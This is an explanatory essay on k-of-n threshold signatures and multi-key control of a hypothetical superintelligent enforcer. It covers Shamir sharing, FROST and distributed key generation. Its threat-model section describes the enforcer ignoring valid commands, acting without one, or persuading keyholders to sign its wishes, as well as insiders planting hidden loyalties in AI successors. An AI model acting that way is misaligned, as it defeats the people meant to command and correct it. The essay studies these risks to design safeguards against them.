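# Threshold and multi-key authorization for commanding a superintelligent rule-enforcer

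## The enforcer and the question of who may command it

Under multi-key authorization, a machine carries out an instruction only after several people or institutions, each holding their own cryptographic key, have approved it. This usually takes the form of a k-of-n threshold, in which any k of the n keyholders can authorize an instruction together, but fewer than k cannot. Companies that store cryptocurrency use such thresholds so that no single employee can move a customer's money, and the organization that coordinates the internet's domain names uses one to protect its master key.

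A similar arrangement might govern a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human at practically every intellectual task. In this scenario, many communities disagree about how to live but share a few rules, which the AI, here called the enforcer, upholds. Under multi-key authorization, the enforcer would act on a command, such as a rule change or a use of force, only when enough keyholders had signed it. No one has built such an enforcer, so no one has tested the safeguard on one. The mathematics of keys is well developed, and engineers have decades of experience with key systems that guard money and infrastructure. But the case for dividing command over a superintelligence is an argument that relies on the history of coups and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

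### Communities under common rules

The setting comes from political philosophy. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) ends with a "framework for utopia", in which people found whatever communities they like and one institution keeps the peace among them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, the framework protects the communities' independence, their freedom to recruit members, and each person's liberty to enter or leave. Nozick expected opposition from "imperialistic" utopians, who would force everyone into a single pattern of life. The blogger Scott Alexander described a fictional version in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard opens an empty archipelago to anyone who can gather enough like-minded settlers, so conservative Christians get one island and lesbian separatists get another. Every community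 helps to pay for the army of a united government, UniGov, which crushes any community that invades a neighbour and also deals with pollution that crosses borders. Anyone who wants to leave can get free passage out at a UniGov embassy, and if the neighbours try to stop her, UniGov destroys their city.

Nozick and Alexander say much more about the rules than about who controls the institution that enforces them. Nozick's minimal state, which he regarded as equivalent to the framework, has no legislature or elections, and as a monopoly it has no competitors to discipline it. That seems to leave constitutional constraints as the only check, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Nozick never mentions any. Alexander stipulates that his wizard does not want to rule.

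The gap matters more once the institution is a superintelligence. The closest existing proposal is probably *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. It imagines that every probe leaving the solar system carries a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which keeps a decisive strategic advantage over the colony that the probe founds. The nightwatchman enforces a narrow code: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise the colonists govern themselves. The nightwatchman also accepts policy updates from "legitimate authorities", for instance after a vote, so whoever controls the updates controls the nightwatchman, at least if it works as intended. Forethought leaves open who votes and how, but it recognizes that a code that is hard to update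 may shut out moral progress, while one that is too easy to update invites rogue actors to rewrite it.

What follows uses only a smaller version of the setting, in which the common rules are that no community may raid another and that anyone may leave. The enforcer may use certain powers on its own judgment, called its standing mandate, and it needs a command for everything else.

### What disappears when one person commands

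Suppose that a single person could give those commands. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. The paper is about a country rather than a league of communities, but the same mechanism applies. Even dictators have always needed soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and a workforce to keep the economy running, and all of these people can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and although some took only a few battalions, somebody still had to persuade those troops to take part.

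Soldiers have often declined orders to assist in coups. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Employees have exposed their companies' misconduct, and citizens have gone on strike. If AI systems loyal to one leader do the jobs of soldiers, officials and workers, the leader no longer needs these people's cooperation. After a coup, a leader with a loyal AI workforce can also replace the allies whom a usurper ordinarily has to keep content.

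Davidson and colleagues expect pressure on developers to build systems that follow the law, and they do not claim that AI systems will be slavishly loyal by default. They worry about cases where developers have trained a military system to follow both the law and the head of state but have never settled which comes first. They also assume that AI surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to take power, and that armies and governments rely on it heavily. Readers might well dispute both assumptions for the near future, but both hold for the enforcer, which is stipulated to be a superintelligence with force at its disposal.

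The enforcer could itself refuse illegal orders, taking over the role of a soldier's conscience. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to do this but doubt that it is sufficient. Laws are ambiguous, authorities disagree about them in a crisis, and an AI that interprets the text entirely on its own may act on a loophole that no one foresaw. Commands to change the rules pose a further difficulty, because an enforcer that checks commands against the rules needs some independent way to tell a proper amendment from a hijacking.

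Their remedy is to spread authority among more people, and they sketch two ways to do this for autonomous weapons. Commanders could divide the weapons among many officers, each in charge of a small group, so that a general could move a large force only through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large force could act as one but take orders only after several people had approved them, with more approvers for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court that could veto unlawful orders. Joint approval suits a single enforcer better, since it cannot be divided among officers. They apply the same idea inside AI companies, where models might refuse to help with sensitive research until several people sign off, and between states. Their precedent for states is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in effect a two-of-two threshold backed only by promises, under which Britain and the United States each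 agreed not to use atomic weapons against third parties without the other's consent.

These are candidate rules, and the authors describe their recommendations as preliminary. They give a plausible explanation of why joint approval should help, but no trial showing that it does.

### Nine communities and five keys

Suppose nine communities live under the enforcer. Each holds one key, and at least five must sign each command. The communities that sign a given command form a quorum.

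Each community's key is a pair of matching numbers, a private key that the community keeps secret and a public key that it shares freely, including with the enforcer. To sign a command, the community computes another number, the digital signature, from the private key and the text of the command. Anyone who has the text, the signature and the public key can check that they match without learning the private key.

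A toy version of RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s, shows the arithmetic. The primes 3 and 11 are multiplied to get 33. The public key consists of 33 and the exponent 3, and the private key is the exponent 7. To sign the number 4, the community raises it to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, a verifier raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. The exponents 3 and 7 undo each other like this for any number from 0 to 32.

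A forger who knows only the public key has to find the 7, and the obvious way is to split 33 into its prime factors, which is easy. Real keys use a product more than 600 digits long. No one has publicly shown how to factor a well-chosen product of that size on an ordinary computer in any useful time, but no one has proved that it must be hard. A large enough quantum computer could do it, and standards bodies have published replacement schemes, which also rest on unproved assumptions. These assumptions deserve more suspicion than usual when one of the parties is a superintelligence.

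Because a command can be long, practical systems first reduce its text to a fixed-length fingerprint, called a hash, and sign the hash. Changing one word of the command changes the hash, so the old signature no longer matches. Signatures alone do not prevent reuse. If five communities sign an order to close a harbour, the same signed order will pass the check again next year. The signed text therefore needs a serial number and an expiry date, and the verifier must record which serial numbers it has already received.

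The enforcer needs a gate, a device or program that checks authorization before an action can take effect. In the simplest design, the gate stores nine public keys and a threshold of five. It checks each command's signatures against the keys, ignores duplicates, and opens if at least five are valid. Five separate signatures on one text are called a multisignature. With secret sharing, a more compact alternative, each community holds only a share of a single key.

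### Four questions about one command

A command might tell the enforcer to stop all ships from leaving the northern community's harbour for thirty days, because northerners have been raiding the coast. Whether this goes well depends on four questions that are easy to confuse.

Authentication concerns who sent the command. If the eastern community's signature passes the gate's check, someone with the eastern private key signed exactly those words. The check gives the same result whether the eastern council, a clerk or a burglar used the key.

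Authorization concerns whether the senders were entitled to give the command. A genuine order from the eastern community alone fails because it carries one valid signature and the rule requires five. Entitlement may also depend on what the command contains. The communities might let five of them order a blockade, require seven to change the right to leave, and forbid a few commands no matter how many sign. A gate can easily apply these distinctions if commands come from a fixed menu. If commands are written in free text, something has to judge which kind each one is, and attackers can target that judgment as a new weakness.

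Obedience concerns whether the enforcer complies. Even with five valid signatures, it might do nothing, close the wrong harbour, or sink the ships it had orders to hold in port.

Restraint concerns whether the enforcer acts only when told. An enforcer that blockades the harbour without a command has either bypassed the gate or has ships the gate never controlled, and neither involves forging a command. The standing mandate complicates this, because the communities presumably want the enforcer to stop a raid without waiting for five councils to convene, as long as it stays within that mandate.

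Keys help directly with authentication and authorization. They can help with obedience and restraint only when combined with something else, such as a gate that the enforcer cannot bypass or training that reliably leads it to respect signatures. Forethought calls this kind of guarantee a crux for its own proposal, and would probably oppose building nightwatchmen at all without strong assurance that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code.

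### Four threats

The danger that multi-key command most obviously addresses is capture, in which one party or coalition gains the power to command the enforcer for its own ends. But an attacker need not be a lone would-be dictator, or even human. The nine-community scheme has to face four kinds of threat:

- A single insider, such as the head of one community, has one key and is four short. This is the case the threshold handles best. An insider who helps to build or maintain the enforcer is a different matter, because he may not need keys. Davidson and colleagues describe how a company's chief executive could direct AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would then pass it on to later generations. They conclude that security has to hold against even the most senior people in a project.

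- An outside thief starts with no keys and must obtain five. That is much harder than stealing one if the communities guard their keys in truly separate ways, and perhaps not much harder if all nine bought the same device. The thief may also have powerful AI of his own. In one of the scenarios in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a president with exclusive access to advanced cyber capabilities hacks a wide range of military AI systems at once.

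- A coalition of k has exactly what the rules require. Five communities that agree to plunder the other four can sign the order, and the gate will open as its designers intended. Davidson and colleagues notice the same problem with committees. If AI systems deferred completely to a committee that interprets their rules, the committee could stage a coup. Courts hold a similar role today, but a supreme court that baselessly claimed legislative and executive power would find few soldiers willing to back it. An enforcer that checks only signatures would have no such reluctance.

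- The enforcer itself is more capable than all nine communities together, and it holds the force that the keys are meant to control. It might ignore a valid command or act without one. It might also leave the gate alone and persuade five keyholders to sign what it wants, in which case every signature would be genuine.

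## Threshold keys: how any k of n holders can authorize a command

Padlocks are an impractical way to make a gate open for any five of nine communities but never for four. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. They need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. This is because every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. Two different groups cannot lack the key to the same lock, because together they have at least six members and must be able to open everything. So each group of five needs its own lock. By the same reasoning, nine communities with a threshold of five would need 126 locks, one for each group of four, and each community would have to carry 70 keys.

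### A secret hidden in a curve

Adi Shamir, a cryptographer then at MIT, used a curve instead of locks to divide a secret among holders. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k−1. The secret is the height at which such a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder's share is the height at one other point. Any k holders can reconstruct the curve and read off the secret. A group of only k−1 holders can't, because a curve through their points could cross the axis at any height.

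In a smaller league of five communities, any three can act together. The secret is 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 31, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 31. A dealer who knows the secret picks two random coefficients, here 4 and 5, and forms f(x) = 7 + 4x + 5x². Community 1 gets f(1) = 16. Community 2 gets 4, the remainder when f(2) = 35 is divided by 31. Communities 3, 4 and 5 get 2, 10 and 28.

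Suppose communities 1, 3 and 5 want to recover the secret, f(0), which is a weighted sum of their shares. The weight of community i, called a Lagrange weight, is the product of j/(j − i) over the other two communities j. For community 1 this gives 3/2 × 5/4, or 15/8. Dividing by 8 modulo 31 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 8 × 4 = 32 leaves a remainder of 1, so the weight is 15 × 4 = 60, which is 29 modulo 31. The same calculation gives weights of 22 and 12 for communities 3 and 5. Their shares are 16, 2 and 28, so the weighted sum is 29 × 16 + 22 × 2 + 12 × 28 = 844. Since 844 = 27 × 31 + 7, the secret is 7.

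Now suppose a thief has the shares of communities 1 and 3 but not a third. If y is community 5's unknown share, the same weights give the secret as 29 × 16 + 22 × 2 + 12y, which reduces to 12 + 12y modulo 31. Because 31 is prime, this expression takes every value from 0 to 30 exactly once as y runs from 0 to 30, so every candidate secret fits the stolen shares. The candidates also fit equally well. The dealer chose among 31 × 31 = 961 equally likely pairs of coefficients, and for each candidate secret exactly one of those pairs produces the two stolen shares. The shares therefore don't change what the thief should believe about the secret. Shamir's general proof is the same argument with k−1 shares.

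A faster computer does not help the thief, since there is nothing for it to compute. But the proof assumes that the dealer picks the coefficients uniformly at random. If the dealer refused to use 0 as the coefficient of x², perhaps because a straight line looked too simple, the thief could rule out 23 as the secret, because the line through the two stolen points crosses the axis there. A predictable random number generator would weaken the scheme far more.

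Shamir lists several practical advantages over locks. A share is no longer than the secret itself. A dealer can also give some holders more weight. With a threshold of three, a company might give its president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. Five of nine fits the pattern he recommends for robustness, n = 2k − 1. The secret survives the destruction of any four shares, and a thief who then sees four of the remaining five still learns nothing about it. The dealer is an obvious weakness because he knows the whole secret, but holders can do without a dealer by generating the key jointly.

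### Rebuilding the key, listing signatures or signing jointly

A split secret can authorize an action if the secret is a signature key. Shamir's example was a company that signs its checks digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the company's key. A signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the check and destroys the key. The device stores no secrets between uses, so nobody has to protect it against inspection.

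However, the whole key briefly exists in one place, and the executives have to trust the device to destroy it. A company could perhaps accept that risk, because it can stop payment on a bad check. But a single signing session on a tampered device would give the device's owner sole command of the enforcer from then on, and the communities might not notice, because his commands would carry valid signatures.

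A multisignature avoids the problem because there is no whole key to rebuild. A threshold signature does have a single key, but it also avoids the problem because the holders use their shares to compute a signature without bringing the shares together.

| Construction | Where the whole private key exists | What the gate stores | What the signature reveals about the quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt key | In one device, during each signing | One public key | Nothing |
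| Multisignature | There is no whole key | Nine public keys and the number five | Which keys signed |
| Threshold signature | Nowhere, if the holders also created it jointly | One public key | Nothing, in the basic design |

Threshold signatures save little space for nine communities. A signature in Ed25519, a widely used scheme, takes 64 bytes, so a list of five takes 320. The more important advantages are that the gate's public key can stay the same while the membership changes, existing software can check the signature, and outsiders cannot see who signed.

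In *Thetacrypt*, Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues (2025) believe that the complexity of threshold cryptography has held back its use, because programmers have to get both the cryptography and the communication between the holders right. Some schemes need a single message from each holder, while others, including the one described next, need several rounds in which the holders respond to each other.

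### FROST, step by step

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a threshold signature in enough detail for programmers to build it. The document represents the consensus of the Crypto Forum Research Group, which advises on cryptography for the internet, but it is not an official standard. FROST is a threshold version of an older kind of signature named after Claus Schnorr.

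A Schnorr signature uses powers of a fixed number. In a toy version, that number is 13 and its powers are taken modulo 311. They repeat every 31 steps, so the exponents follow the same arithmetic modulo 31 as the shares above. The private key is again 7, and the public key is 13⁷, which leaves a remainder of 224. Finding 7 from 224 is the discrete logarithm problem. Anyone can solve it here by trying at most 31 exponents, but real systems typically use elliptic-curve groups with around 2²⁵² elements.

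To sign a command, a lone signer picks a random one-time number r, called a nonce, and computes R = 13ʳ. A hash of R, the public key and the command gives a challenge number c. The signer then computes z = r + 7c, and the signature is the pair (R, z). Anyone can check that 13ᶻ equals R × 224ᶜ, but they can't work out the key from z because they don't know r. Schnorr signatures are easy to split because computing z from the key takes only addition and multiplication. Since the key is a weighted sum of shares, each holder can compute one part of z, and somebody can add up the parts.

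Suppose communities 1, 3 and 5 want to sign. In the first round, each picks two nonces, a hiding nonce and a binding nonce. It keeps both secret and sends a coordinator 13 raised to the power of each nonce. Community 1 picks 3 and 2, so it sends 20 and 169.

In the second round, the coordinator sends all three communities the command and the complete list of these values. Each community checks that its own values are on the list and that it really wants to sign this command. It then hashes the command, the list, the public key and each signer's number to get a binding factor for every signer. From these it computes R, by raising each signer's binding value to that signer's binding factor and multiplying the results together with all the hiding values. The challenge comes from a hash, as before. Suppose it is 5. Each community now computes its signature share, modulo 31:

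hiding nonce + (binding nonce × binding factor) + (weight × key share × challenge)

| Community | Hiding and binding nonce | Binding factor | Weight | Key share | Signature share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 2 | 4 | 29 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 and 5 | 3 | 22 | 2 | 26 |
| 5 | 6 and 4 | 2 | 12 | 28 | 20 |

The coordinator adds the signature shares and gets 52, or 21 modulo 31. R is 234, so the signature is (234, 21), produced without anyone computing the private key, 7. The gate has only the public key and checks the signature as it would a single signer's, by confirming that 13²¹ and 234 × 224⁵ both leave the same remainder, 195.

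The binding factors block a forgery that worked against earlier schemes of this kind. An attacker who took part in many signing sessions at once could choose his nonces after seeing everyone else's, so that the honest signers' answers to many harmless commands added up to a valid answer for a harmful one. With binding factors, any change to the command or the list changes every signer's contribution unpredictably.

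Signers must never reuse nonces. A signature share combines three secret numbers: two nonces and the signer's key share. If a community signs three commands with the same nonces, an attacker gets three linear equations in three unknowns, which is normally enough to solve for the key share. Signers therefore have to delete their nonces after each use, but restoring a signer's memory from a backup could bring deleted nonces back.

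The coordinator never sees a key share and cannot sign anything alone, but it can stall the signing, as can any signer. A single malformed signature share makes the combined signature invalid, though the coordinator can identify the community that sent it by checking each share against that community's public value, then start again without that community. FROST cannot identify a community that fails to answer, so the surrounding software has to detect this.

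### The guarantee and its conditions

The main security goal is that nobody can forge a command while fewer than k holders are corrupted. Whether a scheme meets this goal depends on what else the attacker can do, and cryptographers have graded the possibilities. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale, numbered 0 to 4.

With nine communities and a threshold of five, level 0 covers an attacker who controls up to four communities and wants to forge a command that no honest community has approved. At level 1, some honest communities may have approved the command, as long as they and the communities the attacker controls total fewer than five. For example, the attacker might control two, and two others might have signed in good faith. Security at level 0 implies security at level 1, but the proven limit on the attacker's chance of success can be up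 to 126 times higher, which matters little if the limit is astronomically small at level 0. Level 2 adds attackers who collect approvals in separate sessions and try to combine them. Levels 3 and 4 address tampering with the values from the first round, and level 4 also protects an honest signer from being framed for a forgery.

If a trusted dealer creates the key, FROST reaches level 3 and its faster variant, FROST2, reaches only level 2. If the holders generate the key jointly, as mutually suspicious communities would want, earlier proofs for both schemes establish only level 0 and hence level 1. Wang and colleagues modify FROST2 so that signers authenticate their first-round values, and prove that the modified scheme reaches level 4 with either kind of key generation.

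Their proof, like much of the earlier work, assumes that the attacker decides in advance which holders to corrupt. A real attacker would probably watch who signs what, then bribe or rob whoever looks weakest. The existing proofs that FROST resists such adaptive attackers have limitations. One covers only about half as many corruptions as the threshold allows, which for the nine communities means two rather than four. Another covers the full number but needs stronger assumptions, including one about a less familiar mathematical problem. Anyone building a gate on FROST should know which proof they are relying on.

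### What a signed command has to contain

A serial number and an expiry date are not enough, because signatures protect only what is in the signed string. For an order to close the northern harbour, the fields might look like this:

| Field | In the blockade order | Attack that it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | No ship may leave | Someone rewrites the order after the quorum has signed it |
| Scope | The northern harbour only, without sinking ships | Someone applies the order elsewhere, or by harsher means |
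| Serial number | Order 212 | Someone submits the same order a second time |
| Start and expiry | 1 to 30 June | Someone holds back an unused order until circumstances have changed |
| Hash of the current rules and list of keys | The version in force on 1 June | Someone changes the rules or the keyholders between signing and execution |

The string also needs a fixed format. If two programs write the same order with different spacing, they get different hashes, and a valid signature fails verification. If one string can be read two ways, an attacker can get holders to sign it under one reading and then use the signatures for the other.

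Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, built and tested a format of this sort for present-day AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The format applies only after an agent has halted because a monitor detected sustained drift from the agent's baseline behaviour. The software must not adjust its own baseline to start again. Instead, a registered person signs a decision to resume, to deny the action permanently, or to recalibrate the baseline. The signature covers the decision, its reasons and scope, and the system's record of the event, which includes the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the agent's activity log.

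One test shows why an expiry date cannot replace a serial number. Fernandez submitted the same signed decision 1,000 times. When the software checked only that the decision was no more than 300 seconds old, it accepted all 1,000 copies. Once it also remembered identifiers, it accepted the first copy and rejected the other 999.

The expiry check also lets a gate delete the serial numbers of expired orders. But the two checks rely on the gate's records and clock, which signatures don't protect. A gate that loses its records can accept an order twice, and one whose clock has been tampered with can accept an expired order.

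For more important decisions, Fernandez adds a k-of-n version in which k different people sign the same record, forming a multisignature with each person's name attached. The test used three signers and seven scenarios, with 1,000 runs of each. The software accepted every decision with enough genuine signatures and rejected every one that had too few signatures, a forged signature, or one person counted twice.

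These results show that the program behaves as designed in cases that its author anticipated. They provide little evidence about stolen keys, and Fernandez treats a compromised signer as outside the scope of the basic protocol. The definition of the k-of-n version also omits the time check, though it requires checks of the signatures, the signers' registration and the identifier. A decision with k signatures would apparently stay usable indefinitely until somebody submitted it. The enforcer's gate should check the expiry date no matter how many communities have signed.

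### Finding out who signed

After a disastrous command, the other communities will want to know who authorized it. The toy signature (234, 21) doesn't show this, because communities 2, 3 and 4 could have produced the same pair with suitable nonces. An accountable threshold signature identifies the quorum, either to everyone or to a designated investigator. It need not be much longer, since seven bits can distinguish all 126 possible quorums of five among nine communities.

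A multisignature automatically shows which holders signed. With FROST, the coordinator could keep the individual signature shares as evidence of who signed, since anyone can check each share against the public value of the community that made it. This evidence is reliable only while fewer than k holders are corrupt. It is worthless once k of them have colluded, which is when accountability matters most. Three colluders in the toy league can reconstruct the whole curve, compute that community 2's share is 4, and sign as community 2. In the same way, five of the nine communities could authorize a raid and fabricate evidence that some of their victims had ordered it. The protection against framing in Wang and colleagues' scheme also assumes fewer than k corrupted holders.

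Nine independent keys avoid this weakness because five colluders learn nothing about the other four keys and so cannot sign for anyone else. This seems a good reason to prefer a plain multisignature for a gate with so few keyholders, at least if the communities want to hold one another responsible.

Communities may not always want to be identifiable as signers. A small community that votes to blockade a violent neighbour has reason to fear revenge, and might sign only if its name stays secret. Cryptographers have designed schemes in which only the holder of a separate tracing key can identify the signers. The communities would then have to decide who holds that key, and perhaps split it as well. Either way, an investigator can identify only which key was used, so a community will be blamed if a burglar signs with its key.

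### Could a superintelligence forge a signature?

With Shamir's secret sharing, a thief who has only k−1 shares and no other information cannot find the secret, however intelligent the thief is. This unconditional protection ends when the holders publish a public key. In the toy league, anyone can find the secret without stealing a share by working out which power of 13 leaves a remainder of 224. A real public key also determines its private key, which stays hidden only because finding it takes too much computation. Every signature that the public can check also depends on this limit, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every possible signature until one passed.

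Some older authentication methods are unconditionally secure. The sender and the gate share a secret key, use it for one message and throw it away. But the gate holds the key, so it can produce valid commands as well as check them. An enforcer that could read the gate's memory could authorize itself.

So the signatures have to rest on unproved computational assumptions. Proving any of them would also prove that P is not equal to NP, which is still an open question. The evidence for these assumptions is mostly that experts have looked for fast methods and failed to find them. In 2026, AI systems showed that such failures can be weak evidence that no method exists.

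### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows like 2ᶜⁿ, for some fixed c above zero.

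In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new exponent as n × log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor, which eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. OpenAI also supplied a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound. Researchers soon posted simpler arguments, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another at the end of November.

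A faster method for 3-SAT would in principle give a faster way to forge signatures, because a computer can check a signature quickly and the task of forging one can therefore be translated into a 3-SAT problem. In practice the gain disappears, because the translation has to describe every step of the check, which might take a million variables. For a million variables, the new algorithm's exponent is roughly 0.97 million even if the constant factor is 1, whereas the best known ordinary attack on a typical elliptic-curve key needs only about 2¹²⁶ steps. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than trying every assignment until a problem has at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

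Security arguments for signatures rest on the difficulty of particular problems, such as factoring or discrete logarithms, not on ETH. RSA has long been used despite a known factoring method whose running time grows more slowly than ETH-style growth, which is one reason its keys have to be so long. The refutation of ETH removes support for many results about the difficulty of other problems, such as finding large groups of mutually connected points in a network. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that the refutation does not show that P equals NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

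The indirect lesson is more worrying, because AI systems refuted ETH after specialists had worked with it for 27 years. Two signature schemes, HAWK and SQIsign, also suffered setbacks over the summer. According to Live in the Future (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, although the discovery does not rule out the larger versions of the scheme. Keyfactor (2026) also lists a faster attack on the mathematical problem behind SQIsign. Both schemes were only candidates for future standards, but experts had proposed them to withstand quantum computers. A superintelligence would presumably find more weaknesses than Mythos did.

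### Quantum computers and the state of the standards

A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography by solving the discrete logarithm problem with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. It would need to do this only once against FROST, because the whole private key could be computed from the single public key. The attacker could then authorize commands alone, without having corrupted any holder.

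Estimates of how large the machine must be have fallen quickly. QuantaLabs (2026), a vendor's blog, describes a drop from 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to perhaps 10,000 within three months. The older figure comes from a 2019 estimate for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed hardware and error rates, so the drop does not measure progress on any one machine. But large companies are acting on the trend. QuantaLabs reports that Google has set a 2029 deadline for moving its infrastructure to post-quantum cryptography, and that Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, no longer expects the danger to be as far off as 2035 or later.

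In 2024 the US standards agency NIST approved two replacements for ordinary signatures. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. In May 2026 NIST advanced nine more schemes, including HAWK, to a third round of review.

Threshold signatures are further behind. NIST has called for proposals, and *Thetacrypt* described standardization as under way in early 2025, but the process was still at the candidate stage in 2026. *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, a talk from August 2026, mentions several candidates, including LoTRS, a lattice-based threshold scheme, and Lemur, a post-quantum multisignature. FROST offers no protection against quantum computers. Communities that wanted post-quantum security today could have each keyholder sign with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA and let the gate count the signatures, which is another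 advantage of the plain list.

However, new software brings new mistakes. Bernstein (2026) asks how many post-quantum keys will be breakable because of bugs in hastily written programs, and argues for pairing each post-quantum signature with an elliptic-curve one. If the gate requires both, an attacker has to break both. The enforcer's gate could go further and require three signatures from each community, one based on elliptic curves, one on lattices and one on hash functions.

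A higher threshold would be a poor substitute for this kind of variety. It forces a thief to steal keys from more communities, but someone who discovers a fast way to forge ML-DSA signatures can forge nine almost as easily as five.

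## Creating and replacing keys without a trusted dealer

The dealer in Shamir's scheme chooses the curve, so he knows the secret. In the toy league, whoever picked f(x) = 7 + 4x + 5x² could remember the 7 and sign commands to the enforcer by himself for as long as the gate accepted that key. Watching him erase his files would not help much, since he might have made a copy. He could also hand out shares that do not all lie on the same curve, and the communities might not find out until they tried to sign a command.

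A plain multisignature needs no dealer, because each community makes its own key. The question of a dealer arises only if the communities want a single shared key, for instance so that the gate can store one public key while the membership changes. In 1991 the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published a way for the holders to create such a key together without any of them seeing it whole. This is called distributed key generation, or DKG.

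### Five curves that add up to one

In Pedersen's protocol, every holder acts as a dealer for its own secret, and the shared key is the sum of those secrets. Each community in the toy league picks a random curve and privately sends every other community the curve's height at the recipient's number. The table shows what community 2 has afterward, including the value it computes from its own curve. All arithmetic is modulo 31, except in the last column, which gives 13 raised to the power of each curve's constant term, modulo 311.

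| Community | Its secret curve | Value for community 2 | Public value of the constant term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 10x + 6x² | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 + 5x + 20x² | 9 | 146 |
| 3 | 8 + 21x + 9x² | 24 | 113 |
| 4 | 25 + 17x + 2x² | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 21 + 13x + 30x² | 12 | 195 |
| Combined | 7 + 4x + 5x² | 4 | 224 |

Community 2 adds up its five values and gets 4, which is its share of the combined curve. The private key is again 7, but nobody chose it or knows it. Anyone can compute the public key, 224, by multiplying the five public values.

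The recipients also need to check that their values are consistent. Each community therefore publishes 13 raised to the power of each coefficient of its curve. This commits the community to its curve without revealing the curve, as long as discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Community 1 publishes 20, 126 and 89. When community 2 receives the value 16, it checks that 13¹⁶ and 20 × 126² × 89⁴ leave the same remainder, which is 18. If community 1 had sent 17 instead, 13¹⁷ would have left a remainder of 234, and community 2 would have complained in public about the mismatch.

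Community 1 must answer a complaint by publishing the value it should have sent. If that value also fails the check, or if three or more communities complain, the others leave community 1's curve out of the sum. Publishing the value gives away nothing useful, because a false accuser already knew it and a cheating dealer's secret needs no protection.

### How one participant can bias the key

The complaint procedure has a flaw that lets a community bias the public key. Suppose community 4 wants the key to be below 156, roughly the middle of the range. It deliberately sends community 2 a wrong value and waits for the complaint. By then all the public values have been published, so community 4 can calculate that the key will be 224 with its own curve and 32 without it. It ignores the complaint, the others drop its curve, and the key is 32. If it had preferred 224, it would have answered the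 complaint correctly and stayed in.

If half of all keys have a certain property, being able to choose between two keys raises the odds of getting it from one half to about three quarters. Each further accomplice doubles the number of keys to choose from, so four conspirators among the nine communities could choose among as many as 16. A participant who can publish last has an even greater advantage, because he can try thousands of curves in private and publish the one he likes. Requiring everyone to publish a hash of their public values beforehand prevents this, but not the trick with the complaint.

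Pedersen's protocol was simple and efficient, and according to Fouque and Stern in *One Round Threshold Discrete-Log Key Generation without Private Channels*, people long believed it was secure. The flaw came to light only in 1999. *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2007), the journal version of the 1999 work, describes the attack and a repair. In the repaired protocol, the holders first commit to their curves in a form that reveals nothing about the eventual public key. They then settle all complaints and fix the list of contributors before publishing the values that determine the key. A contributor who refuses to cooperate at that point can't withdraw his contribution, because the others have enough shares to reconstruct it.

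The repair requires extra communication, and a league that uses Schnorr signatures may not need it. A biased key is still secret, and Gennaro and colleagues also proved that Pedersen's original protocol is secure enough for a threshold Schnorr scheme. *Aggregatable Distributed Key Generation* extends this result to a wider class of signatures and encryption schemes. The modern definition of full security, as Katz states it, is stricter. It requires that an adversary can neither bias the public key nor stop the honest parties from finishing.

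A more serious attack on the same family of protocols depends on the threshold. With a threshold of k, it takes k points to determine a curve, so if fewer than k honest holders check a dishonest holder's values, their checks don't fully determine his curve. He can use the remaining freedom to cancel everyone else's contribution, and then he alone knows the key. Sigma Prime, a security firm, reports that this attack first turned up in drand, a service that produces public random numbers, and that the remedy there was to set the threshold closer to half the number of holders.

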